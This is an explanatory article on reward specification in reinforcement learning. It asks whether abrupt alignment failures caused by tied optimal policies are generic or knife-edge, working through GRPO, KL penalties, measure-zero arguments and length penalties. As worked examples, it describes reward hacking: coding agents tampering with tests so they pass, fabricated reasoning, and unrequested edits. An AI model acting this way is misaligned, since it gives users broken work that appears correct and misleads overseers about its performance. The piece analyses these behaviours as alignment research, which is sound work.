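# Are discontinuous alignment failures generic or knife-edge? Ties in reward specification

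## Rewards, optimal policies and the meaning of generic

In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each thing a system might do, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, to match models to human preferences and to improve them at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Choosing the scores is called reward specification, and it is hard to do well because a model can often get a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

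Some of the resulting failures look abrupt, with the trained model behaving quite differently after designers adjust a reward slightly or leave out a requirement that seemed minor. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains many such failures by ties. When two behaviours earn exactly the same reward and nothing earns more, both are optimal, and an arbitrarily small change to the reward can leave only one of them optimal. But exact ties are, in a precise mathematical sense, vanishingly rare among all possible reward functions. Whether ties can explain these failures therefore depends on the rewards that developers actually use.

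### A coding task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a bug and return the fix as a short patch. An automated test suite then runs on the result. The assistant could fix the bug and return the patch as asked. It could edit the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. Or it could fix the bug but ignore the requested format, say by returning the whole file with a page of commentary.

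Tampering of this kind does occur. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, expected outputs and assertions among the ways coding agents cheat, along with code written to fit only the visible tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the model's developers, describes a milder variant in which agents found a published fix online and built their patches from it. Their patches passed the tests, but this didn't show that the agents had worked out the repair themselves.

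*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to frame such a task as reinforcement learning. The state is the user's request plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, a word or a fragment of one, to the text. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, when a test suite or a scoring model assigns one number to the whole response. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability for every possible next token in each state. Many methods of preference training instead treat the whole response as a single action, which is often simpler.

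A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so delay doesn't reduce a reward. A 200-token solution and a 400-token solution that both pass the tests then earn the same reward, so they tie. With γ at 0.999, they would earn about 0.82 and 0.67 of the full reward, and the shorter one would be better. Xu's theorems assume γ is strictly below 1, but his discussion treats short and long correct answers as equally good. With a single reward at the end, that is exactly true only when γ is 1.

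The optimal action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For text, where each action leads to one definite next state s′, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher Q. A policy is optimal if it gives probability only to optimal actions. The reward-policy map takes a reward function to an optimal policy, and where several policies are optimal it needs some rule for choosing among them.

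Suppose the assistant has read the program, and its next token will begin an edit to either the faulty function or the test file. If passing the tests is worth 1 and both edits can lead to that, both actions have a Q of 1, because Q assumes that every later token is chosen optimally. A clumsy opening also has a Q of 1 if later tokens can still repair it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also defines a value that assumes the model continues with its current policy. By that measure, a model that completes seven in ten honest fixes gets 0.7 for editing the function and perhaps nearly 1 for tampering with the tests, so actions that tie in optimal value can differ in value under the current policy.

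### Training reward and true reward

The training reward is the score that training actually maximises. The true reward is the score that would express everything the designers want. Nobody has the true reward written down, but for the coding task one can make up plausible numbers:

| What the assistant does | Training reward | Missing part | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug, in the requested format | 1 | 0 | 1 |
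| Fixes the bug, ignores the format | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tampers with the tests | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Fails the tests honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns follow Xu's decomposition, in which the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Here the missing part covers formatting and honesty. Tampering scores worse than an honest failure because it leaves the user with a broken program that appears to work. Reward hacking means raising the training reward while leaving the true reward unchanged or lowering it.

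Researchers can sometimes approximate the missing part with a second, better check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on programming problems. The reward came from a leaky checker plus a small format reward, and a strict checker was used only for auditing. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, and the gap between scores on the two suites grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. A held-out suite is still only a proxy for what the user wants, though a much better one than the visible tests.

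### Where training rewards come from

In training on human preferences, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score r, so that the scores predict people's choices. Under the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. If the difference is 1, the predicted probability is about 73%; if it is 0.1, about 52.5%; and if the scores are equal, 50%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the coding task, a reviewer who checks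 only whether the tests passed will tend to rate undetected tampering as highly as a real fix, and the fitted scores will reflect that.

Training on checked answers replaces the people with a program. The checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the tests, and returns a binary reward of 1 for outputs it accepts and 0 for the rest. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of responses to one request, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely. Suppose that of eight attempts at the bug, four are honest fixes, one ignores the format, one tampers with the tests and two fail. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation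 is about 0.43, so each failure gets −1.73 and each of the six passing attempts gets +0.58, including the one that tampers with the tests.

Developers often combine either kind of reward with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, so that training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the model that training started from. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the starting model fixes the bug properly 60% of the time, ignores the format 25%, tampers 5% and fails 10%. With β at 0.1, the probability of failure falls almost to zero. The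 other three outcomes earn equal reward, so they keep their old proportions and end up at about 67%, 28% and 6%.

The last calculation illustrates a general point from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). With a binary reward and no penalty, infinitely many policies are optimal, since any mixture of accepted responses scores 1. Any positive β makes one policy uniquely optimal. As β shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches the starting model restricted to accepted responses. Xu therefore calls the penalty a tie-breaker. It breaks the tie by closeness to the starting model, so it favours honesty only so far as the starting model was honest. Dymetman also notes that some recent work drops the penalty.

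### Ties, gaps and almost all rewards

A tie exists when two or more behaviourally different actions or policies are optimal under the same reward. The first three rows of the table tie under the training reward but not under the true reward.

The gap is the difference in value between the best action or policy and the runner-up, so a tie is a gap of zero. A policy with a positive gap over every alternative is a strict optimum. If a reward model scores the honest fix at 2.3 and its nearest rival at 1.3, the gap is 1, and the honest fix still scores highest as long as every score changes by less than 0.5. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) shows more generally that, when the objective is average reward over an unlimited horizon, a uniquely optimal policy remains uniquely optimal in all sufficiently similar problems.

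A near-tie is a gap small enough for errors, noise or regularisation in training to outweigh it. If the rival had scored 2.29 and refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons typically shifted scores by 0.05, refitting could easily reverse the 0.01 gap between them. Whether a gap counts as a near-tie therefore depends on how large these disturbances are, which is not true of an exact tie.

"Measure zero" is the exact term for "vanishingly rare". If a point is chosen at random on a line one metre long, with every position equally likely, the chance that it lands within a millimetre of the midpoint is 0.2%. The chance that it lands within a thousandth of a millimetre is 0.0002%. Landing exactly on the midpoint is possible but has probability zero, because a single point has no length. Similarly, if each point on a sheet of paper stands for a pair of scores, one for the honest fix and one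 for tampering, the pairs with equal scores form a line, which has no area.

A property is generic if it holds for all reward functions in a stated family except a set of measure zero. It is knife-edge if it depends on an exact equality that arbitrarily small changes destroy. Having a single best behaviour is generic among rewards that can take any real values. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that when a reward function is drawn from any continuous distribution, two distinct options in a finite set tie for best with probability zero.

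The family has to be stated because the probability of a tie depends on it. If three responses each score 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally likely, a single response has the highest score in only three combinations. The other five are ties, so a tie has probability five eighths in this family, while in another family it has probability zero.

### The puzzle and its three parts

Xu applies the idea of tied optima to three kinds of failure. In spurious reasoning, a model reaches the right answer but gives an argument that is invalid or that it didn't use to find the answer. In deception, a model cheats while appearing to do the task. In disobedience, a model solves the problem but ignores the user's instructions about format, length or language. He argues that language leaves many equally good ways to continue, that incomplete rewards don't distinguish between them, and that the optimal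 policy is therefore fragile. If ties have measure zero, he seems to be explaining common failures by a condition that almost never holds.

The puzzle is easier to handle as three separate questions, because the answers come apart.

Does the policy jump? This asks whether a small change in the reward produces a large change in optimal behaviour. A jump can be welcome. Add a bonus of 0.01 for the requested format to the coding reward, and the response that ignores the format drops out of the optimal set at once, however small the bonus. Xu gives examples like this himself, as a method of reward design. (The bonus does nothing about tampering, since an assistant can tamper with the tests and still return a tidy patch.)

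Whether a policy is bad depends on how it does under the true reward, and it can be bad even when no policies tie under the specified reward. Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake, so that a correct program fails it. The honest fix now earns 0 and tampering earns 1. Tampering is the strict optimum by a gap of 1, so it stays optimal under any small change to the reward. The policy is as bad as before, but there is no discontinuity nearby. One group of Xu's results concerns such discontinuities, while another shows only that a policy trained on an incomplete reward can fall short under the true one.

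Whether a particular reward lies near a tie depends on which responses it scores equally, how large the gaps between its other scores are, and how much noise there is in training. Theorems about jumps and examples of bad behaviour therefore cannot answer the question. The measure-zero result answers it for a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but developers do not choose rewards that way. They write a checker that returns 0 or 1, or fit a network to people's comparisons, and then add a penalty or a bonus for whatever went wrong the last time.

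## How a tie makes the optimal policy jump

Xu's argument goes from the reward to the optimal action values, then to the set of optimal actions, and then to a policy. A small change in the reward changes the values only slightly. It can have a large effect only in the later steps, when two actions are tied for best and a rule selects between them.

### Optimal values change gradually

Suppose every reward changes by at most ε. The value of following a fixed policy is a discounted sum of rewards, so it changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). This limit holds for every policy, so it also holds for the optimal value Q of every action in every state. With γ at 0.99, a reward change of 0.001 moves Q by at most 0.1. Xu treats this bound as standard. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, where the transition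 probabilities may change as well as the rewards.

The bound is infinite when γ is 1, the usual setting for language models. For text, this barely weakens the argument. If a response earns a single reward at its end, a token's Q is the highest final reward the token can still lead to, so changing every final reward by at most ε changes every Q by at most ε.

### The set of optimal actions can shrink suddenly

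If two actions are each worth 1 and a third is worth 0.4, adding 0.001 to the second means the first is no longer optimal. Adding a billionth would have the same effect. The third action, however, can become optimal only if the gap of 0.6 closes. If no value changes by more than 0.3, the third action can at most tie for the highest value.

Mathematicians call this one-sided stability upper hemicontinuity. Suppose reward functions R₁, R₂, … converge to R₀, and actions a₁, a₂, …, with each aₙ optimal for Rₙ, converge to a₀. The set of optimal actions is upper hemicontinuous at R₀ if a₀ must then be optimal for R₀. When the actions are tokens from a finite vocabulary, a converging sequence of actions eventually stops changing, so the condition is just that an action optimal for rewards arbitrarily close to R₀ is also optimal for R₀. An action that falls clearly short at R₀ therefore can't become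 optimal under a very small change in the reward.

The other half of continuity, lower hemicontinuity, requires every action that is optimal at R₀ to stay optimal, or have an optimal action close to it, under all nearby rewards. A tie violates this requirement. Xu derives upper hemicontinuity from Berge's maximum theorem, a general result about how the solutions of an optimisation problem vary, and attributes unstable policies to the failure of lower hemicontinuity.

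Without ties, the optimal policy is stable. Xu proves that if every state has exactly one optimal action, both for R₀ and for all reward functions near it, then the reward-policy map is continuous at R₀. Xu interprets this to mean that small adjustments to a reward model lead only to minor, predictable changes in the generated text. With a finite vocabulary, any change of token is a jump, so continuity means that the optimal policy doesn't change at all until the reward has moved far enough to create a tie.

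Stability can also vary from state to state under a single reward. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when all Q-values change by a limited amount, the optimal action can change only in states where the gap between the best and second-best actions is small. For example, a language model might have one clearly best token in the middle of a word and several tied ones at the start of the next sentence.

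### Building a reward that flips the choice

Suppose that at R₀ some state s₀ has a finite number of tied optimal actions, and that a rule for choosing among them picks a₁. Xu's discontinuity theorem shows that some reward functions arbitrarily close to R₀ make a different tied action, a₂, the only optimal action in s₀. The rule must pick a₂ for all of these reward functions, so the policy jumps. This happens whatever the rule is. For example, if the rule picks the first tied action in alphabetical order, slightly raising the reward for the second makes the policy switch to it.

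A direct proof would change one reward and follow the effect through Q. This is awkward, because the value of an action depends on the values of everything that can come after it, and some processes return to states they have already visited. Xu works backwards instead. He first writes down the Q-function he wants, which is the old one with a small amount ε added at a₂ in s₀ and nothing added at the other tied actions. (In continuous spaces he has to spread the addition over a smooth bump around that point. With finitely many states and actions it can be zero everywhere else.) He then rearranges the Bellman equation to find the reward that produces this Q-function:

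R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Each Q-function determines exactly one reward in this way, and it is the optimal Q-function for that reward. If the next state is random, the last term is an average over the possible next states.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a₁ and a₂ in s₀ each end the episode with a reward of 1. One step earlier, an action b leads to s₀ and earns no reward, so its Q is 0.9. If we raise the Q of a₂ to 1.001 and hold every other Q fixed, the rearranged equation gives a₂ a reward of 1.001 and b a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.001, or −0.0009. This penalty cancels the increase in the value of s₀, so the Q of b stays at 0.9. Now a₂ is strictly optimal in s₀, and no reward has changed by more than 0.001. Xu bounds the change by (1 + γ)ε, which is 0.0019 here. This bound is looser than necessary, because the addition to Q and the correction for later values have opposite signs, so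 no reward ever changes by more than ε.

*IQ-Learn* (2021), an earlier method for learning from demonstrations, uses a similar inversion to convert between rewards and Q-functions. The conversion is one-to-one for a fixed policy and for "soft" values, which include a bonus for randomness. Xu instead inverts the equation for optimal values, which contains a maximum.

For text with a single final reward and γ = 1, the proof doesn't need any of this. Adding a small bonus ε to the final score of one tied response gives every token on the way to that response a higher Q than any alternative that leads away from it, so this one bonus breaks every tie along the path.

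Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the discontinuity. Suppose the rule gives each of m tied actions a probability of 1/m. After the perturbation, a₂ has probability 1 and the others have 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is (m − 1)/m. This is 1/2 for two tied actions, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten, and it doesn't shrink as ε goes to zero.

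Choosing uniformly among m tied actions gives the smallest worst-case jump of any mixture. Any mixture gives at least one action a probability of 1/m or less, so a perturbation in favour of that action moves the policy by at least (m − 1)/m, which is never below 1/2. Removing the jump requires changing the objective as well as the choice rule, for instance by adding a bonus for randomness, which Xu proves is enough.

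### Honest and fabricated reasoning

A one-state example shows why a jump can matter even though the training values hardly change. Suppose a model can answer a mathematics question either by deriving the answer honestly or by guessing it and fabricating a derivation to fit. Both responses give the right answer and earn a training reward of 1, but the true reward is 1 for the honest derivation and 0 for the fabricated one.

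| Training reward for honest reasoning | Training reward for fabricated reasoning | Optimal policy | Best training value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1 | Honest | 1.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Any mixture | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.001 | Fabricated | 1.001 | 0 |

The bonus in the last row might come from a scoring model that gives slightly higher scores to confident prose. If the tie-breaking rule happens to choose honest reasoning, adding this bonus to the tied case raises the best training value from 1 to 1.001 and lowers the true value from 1 to 0. The best training value is the same in the first and last rows, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would see no sign that anything had changed between them.

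More generally, if no reward changes by more than ε, a policy that was optimal before the change has a value within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum after it. A jump caused by a tiny perturbation therefore makes little difference to the policy's value under the training reward. Any serious loss must come from the part of the true reward that training left out.

For the same reason, the size of the jump doesn't measure the harm. If the two responses were both valid proofs, one by algebra and one by geometry, the same bonus would move the policy just as far, from always giving one to always giving the other, and the user would lose nothing. Choosing one tied response over the other is worse only if it has lower true reward.

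### Breaking ties on purpose

Designers can also break ties deliberately. Xu uses the construction above to prove a tie-breaker proposition: for any two tied actions and any ε > 0, some reward function within ε of the original makes whichever action the designer prefers strictly better than the other. The small format bonus in the coding task works this way. Xu also applies the idea to length. If short and long correct answers tie, a penalty on each token makes the shortest correct answer the best.

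His main practical case is L1, a model that Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added to each mathematics problem an instruction to think for a number of tokens drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. A response earned 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, minus 0.0003 for each token over or under the requested length. If the request was for 1,000 tokens, correct responses of 1,000, 1,100 and 2,000 tokens earned 1, 0.97 and 0.7. With a reward for correctness alone, they would all have earned 1.

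The penalty grows with the distance from the requested length. If the request is for 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns only 0.55, and a longer correct answer, up to 2,000 tokens, earns more. After 700 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model missed the requested length by about 3% on average on mathematics problems. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, which were not part of this training, it missed by 20 to 40%.

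It is less clear that the penalty works only by breaking ties. A pure tie-breaker would decide only between responses that were already equal. This penalty is 0.0003 for each token by which a response misses the requested length, so a miss of more than about 3,333 tokens outweighs the reward for a correct answer. If the request is for 100 tokens, a correct response of 4,000 tokens earns −0.17, while a wrong response of exactly 100 tokens earns 0.

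Misses that large are possible only when the request is near one end of the range and the response is near the other. But the penalty also matters at ordinary lengths, because longer reasoning tends to be more accurate. Going 300 tokens over the request lowers the reward by 0.09, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 9 percentage points. If the reward depended only on correctness, any increase would be worthwhile. The penalty therefore changes which policy is best even among policies that never tied.

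The results fit this reading. Xu describes L1 as controlling length without weakening reasoning, and L1 does beat S1, an earlier method that controls length by forcing the model to stop or continue. Aggarwal and Welleck also compare L1 with the same underlying model trained without length control, and the exact-length version of L1 scores about 1% lower. Most of that difference comes from AIME, a set of hard competition problems on which the unconstrained model can write at great length.

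The second version, L1-Max, comes closer to a pure tie-breaker. It treats the requested length as an upper limit and multiplies the length score by correctness, so every wrong answer earns 0 and can never beat a correct one. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and shorter correct answers earn more, up to 1. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without length control. The cap also brings back some ties. If the coefficient is still 0.0003, every correct answer at least 1,667 tokens under the limit earns 1.

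In *side effects of length penalty in rl* (2026), Luc Feron and a co-author ran a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and penalised only correct answers, based on their length relative to the other correct attempts at the same problem. At a penalty strength of 0.4, a correct answer always earned between 0.6 and 1, and a wrong one earned 0. Accuracy on competition mathematics held up, but behaviour on other tasks changed.

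One of these tasks was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. The original model was right 94% of the time, usually by going through the text word by word. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its errors it had judged whole paragraphs at once. With 100 attempts per model, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. However, when a hint in the question led it to switch its answer, the trained model was more likely than the original to acknowledge in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. About 59% of that improvement remained after the experimenters adjusted for the trained model's shorter responses.

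These penalties were far too large to test the effect of an infinitesimal change, but they illustrate a practical difficulty with deliberate tie-breaking. Short correct answers differ from long ones in more than length, so a penalty that selects for length may also select for some of the other differences.

### How much the theorem proves

The discontinuity theorem shows that some small perturbation flips the choice at a tie. The proof picks a perturbation that does this, but an accidental error could just as well favor the original choice. Suppose random noise changes the scores of the tied responses, independently and with the same distribution for each. Each response is then equally likely to score highest, so the expected true value of the highest-scoring response is the average over the tied responses. In the reasoning example this is 0.5, the same as a uniform choice gave before the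 noise. This is a loss if the model was previously honest and a gain if it was fabricating.

A typical error is harmful only if the errors in real rewards tend to favour bad behaviour. That is quite plausible when, for example, people rate persuasive answers they can't check, but it depends on how people rate and doesn't follow from the theorem. Xu writes that in his theory the direction of a perturbation matters more than its scale. This is right at an exact tie, where a perturbation of any size can change the optimal policy. Away from a tie, scale matters first, because a perturbation smaller than about half the gap doesn't change the optimal policy, whatever its direction.

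Training may also not produce the optimal policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. It proves that if two rewards differ only on responses that the starting model is very unlikely to give, the resulting policies stay close together over a limited period of training. If fabricated reasoning is rare enough at the start, a bonus of 0.001 can therefore make it the unique optimum and still have almost no effect on the trained model.

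Some reward errors can even speed up training. Shang and colleagues show that if a mediocre response starts out more likely than the best one, it can absorb probability and delay progress towards the best one for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre response too low can reduce this delay. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients, so experiments are needed to determine how large these effects are in full-scale training. Xu acknowledges that his analysis describes the true optimum and leaves out the noise of practical algorithms. He suggests that when there is a tie, this noise could make a policy drift during training or differ from run to run, but he leaves a full analysis to future work.

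The proofs also don't show that ties are common. Xu remarks after his theorems that the map from rewards to policies is stable only under "strong structural conditions" that make optimal actions unique, and that without them it is "generally unstable". This is, if anything, too weak for tied rewards, because every rule for choosing an optimal policy jumps at every tie between finitely many actions. Extending the claim to reward functions in general would need separate support, since each discontinuity proof assumes a tie.

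Xu supports this by pointing out that there can be equally good ways to continue a text. But readers' indifference doesn't guarantee equal Q-values under the training reward. A learned reward model may score two phrasings slightly differently even if any reader would accept both, and then one of them is strictly optimal.

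## Why exact ties are rare and why changing a reward still crosses them

Two policies tie only when their scores are exactly equal, which requires an exact coincidence among the rewards. For problems with finitely many states and actions, a short proof shows that the rewards producing ties have measure zero and lie on flat surfaces separating the rewards that favour one policy from those that favour another. A random reward almost never lands on one of these surfaces, but a developer who gradually changes a reward may have to cross one.

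### Each tie lies on a hyperplane

The proof uses discounted visit counts. For a fixed policy and starting point, a state's visit count is the sum, over all steps k, of γ^k times the probability of being in that state at step k. If x lists these counts and r lists the rewards for the same states, the policy's value is x · r, the sum of each state's count times its reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9. Policy A collects a reward r₁ immediately and r₂ one step later, while policy B collects nothing at first and r₃ one step later. Their visit counts are (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9), so they tie only if r₁ + 0.9r₂ = 0.9r₃. This equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of rewards. A plane has no volume, so rewards drawn from any distribution with a probability density on that space fall on it with probability zero.

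Two policies with different visit counts x and x′ tie when (x − x′) · r = 0. This equation describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the reward space. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses this fact to prove that optimal policies are almost always unique. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are mⁿ such policies for n states and m actions. Three states and two actions give 8 policies and 28 pairs, so there are at most 28 hyperplanes from any one starting point. Each hyperplane has zero volume in the reward space, and so does any finite number of them combined.

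Allowing randomised policies doesn't change the conclusion. A randomised policy's visit counts are a weighted average of the visit counts of deterministic policies, so it can achieve the best value only by mixing deterministic policies that already tie for it.

The proof also covers language models, provided that responses have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens, and the number of hyperplanes is even larger but still finite. The more important assumption is that the reward comes from a distribution with a density, which excludes a checker that returns only 0 or 1.

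### Policies that tie under every reward

The proof fails when two policies have identical visit counts. Then x − x′ is zero, and the policies tie whatever the reward is.

Two actions with the same consequences tie under every reward that depends only on the state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses rewards of this kind, so if two buttons open the same door, pressing either is equally good. A reward that also depends on the action could favour one of the buttons. With text, different tokens always lead to different states because the state includes everything written so far, so no two tokens tie for this reason when the reward can depend on the whole text.

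Some policies also differ only in states they never reach. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that visit counts determine a policy's behaviour only in the states it visits. If a coding assistant always edits the faulty function and never opens the test file, its value from the usual starting point doesn't depend on what it would do with the test file open.

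Whether this counts as a tie depends on how one defines an optimal policy. The definition based on Q-values requires the best action in every state, including states the policy never reaches. Under that definition, almost every reward determines a unique best action even in unreached states, apart from actions with identical consequences. But training collects rewards only from states the model reaches. The model's behaviour in other states depends on how it generalises, which can matter if users later put it in one of them.

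### Ties in random environments

Ties are also rare when the reward stays fixed and the environment varies. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, for any non-constant reward over states, almost every environment has exactly one optimal deterministic policy. The environments range over all possible transition probabilities for n states and m actions.

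The hyperplane argument doesn't apply to transition probabilities, because a policy's value isn't linear in them. Changing one probability can change how often the policy visits every state. With discounting, however, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities, and the denominator is never zero, so the value is a real analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A real analytic function on this space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Two policies therefore almost never tie if their values differ in at least one environment.

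Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which the two policies don't tie. They pick a state where the policies choose different actions, and make the first policy's action there always lead to the state with the highest reward. Every other action, in every state, leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The first policy then earns more at every step. Similar arguments work for rewards summed over a finite number of steps and for long-run average reward. The exception is a one-step problem whose starting distribution leaves out some states, because policies that differ only in those states tie in every environment.

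This theorem doesn't settle much about text generation. When a model writes a token, the text grows by exactly that token, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Such environments lie on the boundary of the space that Harwood and colleagues study. That boundary has measure zero, so ties could be common throughout it without contradicting the theorem.

Randomness in the environment can separate policies that would otherwise get the same coarse reward. Suppose an unreliable test suite passes one correct patch 97% of the time and another 96%. The patches then have different expected rewards, even if the reward is binary. If the suite always passed both, their expected rewards would be equal.

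### Two meanings of "almost all"

In a finite problem, a unique optimum is also stable. Changing every reward by at most ε moves a policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if a policy's value exceeds that of every policy with different visit counts by at least g, it stays optimal as long as ε is below g(1 − γ)/2. If γ is 0.9 and g is 1, this limit is 0.05.

This requires a runner-up, which a finite problem guarantees. Suppose instead that action 0 is worth 1 and there are infinitely many other actions, with action n worth 1 − 1/n. Action 0 is the only optimal action, but it has no positive gap over all the others, because their values get arbitrarily close to 1.

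Rewards with a unique optimum therefore make up almost all of a finite-dimensional reward space in two senses. They have full measure, so a random reward is almost certain to be one of them. They also form an open and dense set, because each has a neighbourhood of rewards with the same optimum and every tied reward has untied ones arbitrarily close to it. Topologists use a slightly weaker condition and call a property generic if it holds on a residual set, meaning a set that contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets.

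A set can be small in one of these senses and large in the other, even on the number line. For example, we can put a small open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1 so that the lengths add up to 0.001. The union is open and dense, but a random point between 0 and 1 has at most a 0.1% chance of being in it. *Prevalence*, by Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, gives several examples of residual sets with measure zero, including the set of Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate unusually well. Ties in finite problems avoid this conflict because they lie on a finite set of hyperplanes, which is small in both senses.

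Infinite-dimensional spaces have no useful notion of volume. The possible rewards for a robot that can stand anywhere in a room form such a space, because the reward can vary from point to point. A ball in this kind of space contains infinitely many separate balls with a quarter of its radius. If volume doesn't depend on location, these smaller balls all have the same volume, which must be zero if the large ball's volume is finite. In the usual function spaces, countably many of the smaller balls cover the whole space, so it would have volume zero too.

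Hunt and colleagues therefore use a different test. They call a set shy if some probability distribution on a compact region gives probability zero to the set and to every shifted copy of it. A property is prevalent if its exceptions form a shy set. To show that the rewards that tie two particular policies form a shy set, we only need to find one bonus that the two policies collect in different amounts. Adding a random multiple of this bonus to any reward will almost certainly leave the policies untied.

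A set in a function space can be residual without being prevalent, and vice versa (*Prevalent uniqueness in ergodic optimisation*, 2020). In the setting of that paper, the set of functions with a unique optimum is both. Ergodic optimisation is the search for the long-run behaviour of a dynamical system that gives a chosen function the highest average. The function corresponds to a reward, and the long-run behaviour to a policy's visit counts.

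Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization*, prove the stronger result that, for a large class of function spaces, countably many hypersurfaces, which are like hyperplanes but can bend, cover all the functions with tied optima. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) extends the residual and prevalent results to problems in which the long-run behaviour must also satisfy linear constraints.

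Countably many surfaces can still be dense, as the fractions are on the number line. A function with a unique optimum may therefore have tied functions arbitrarily close to it, which can't happen in a finite problem. Continuity limits the threat to stability. Jenkinson and colleagues also show that the set of optimal behaviours varies continuously wherever the optimum is unique, so any ties very close to such a function must be between very similar behaviours.

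### Reward space divides into cones

In a finite problem, the rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a cone with flat sides. The sides are flat because each comparison with another policy limits these rewards to one side of a hyperplane. The region is a cone because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change any comparison. Together, the cones of all the policies fill the reward space, and tie boundaries are the surfaces where cones with different optimal policies meet.

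The cones are convex, so if a policy is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for any weighted average of them. Averaging two reward functions that both make honest fixes optimal therefore can't make tampering strictly better, however different the functions are otherwise.

Some changes to a reward never move it towards a boundary. Karwowski and colleagues describe one kind, potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number φ to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same however large the change.

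A few policies are optimal only on the boundaries between regions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example that amounts to an agent choosing between two rooms. It can stay in either one or keep alternating between them, and its reward at each step depends only on the room it is in. If one room gives more reward, staying there is better than alternating. Alternating is optimal only if both rooms give exactly the same reward, so a designer who wanted this behaviour would need an exact tie. By contrast, behaviour that is strictly optimal for even one reward is optimal throughout a cone of rewards with positive volume.

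Suppose a developer changes a reward continuously, starting where policy A is the unique optimum and ending where A is no longer optimal. The difference between A's value and the highest value among policies that behave differently is positive at the start and negative at the end. It changes continuously, so at some point it must be zero, and there A and another policy are tied for best. Every continuous path between the two rewards therefore crosses a tie, however carefully the developer chooses it. Similarly, a random point on a map is almost never exactly on a border, but every road from one country to its neighbour crosses one.

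Developers usually change rewards in steps, so they may never train on the tied reward itself. The optimal policy will still be different after the step that crosses the tie.

### Changing a penalty weight

Suppose a coding agent can follow one of three policies. Policy A completes every task but makes changes the user didn't ask for in half of them. Policy B completes 80% of tasks and makes unrequested changes in 10%. Policy C completes half of the tasks and never makes an unrequested change. The reward is 1 for each completed task, minus a penalty w for each task with unrequested changes.

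| Penalty weight w | A: 1.0 − 0.5w | B: 0.8 − 0.1w | C: 0.5 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
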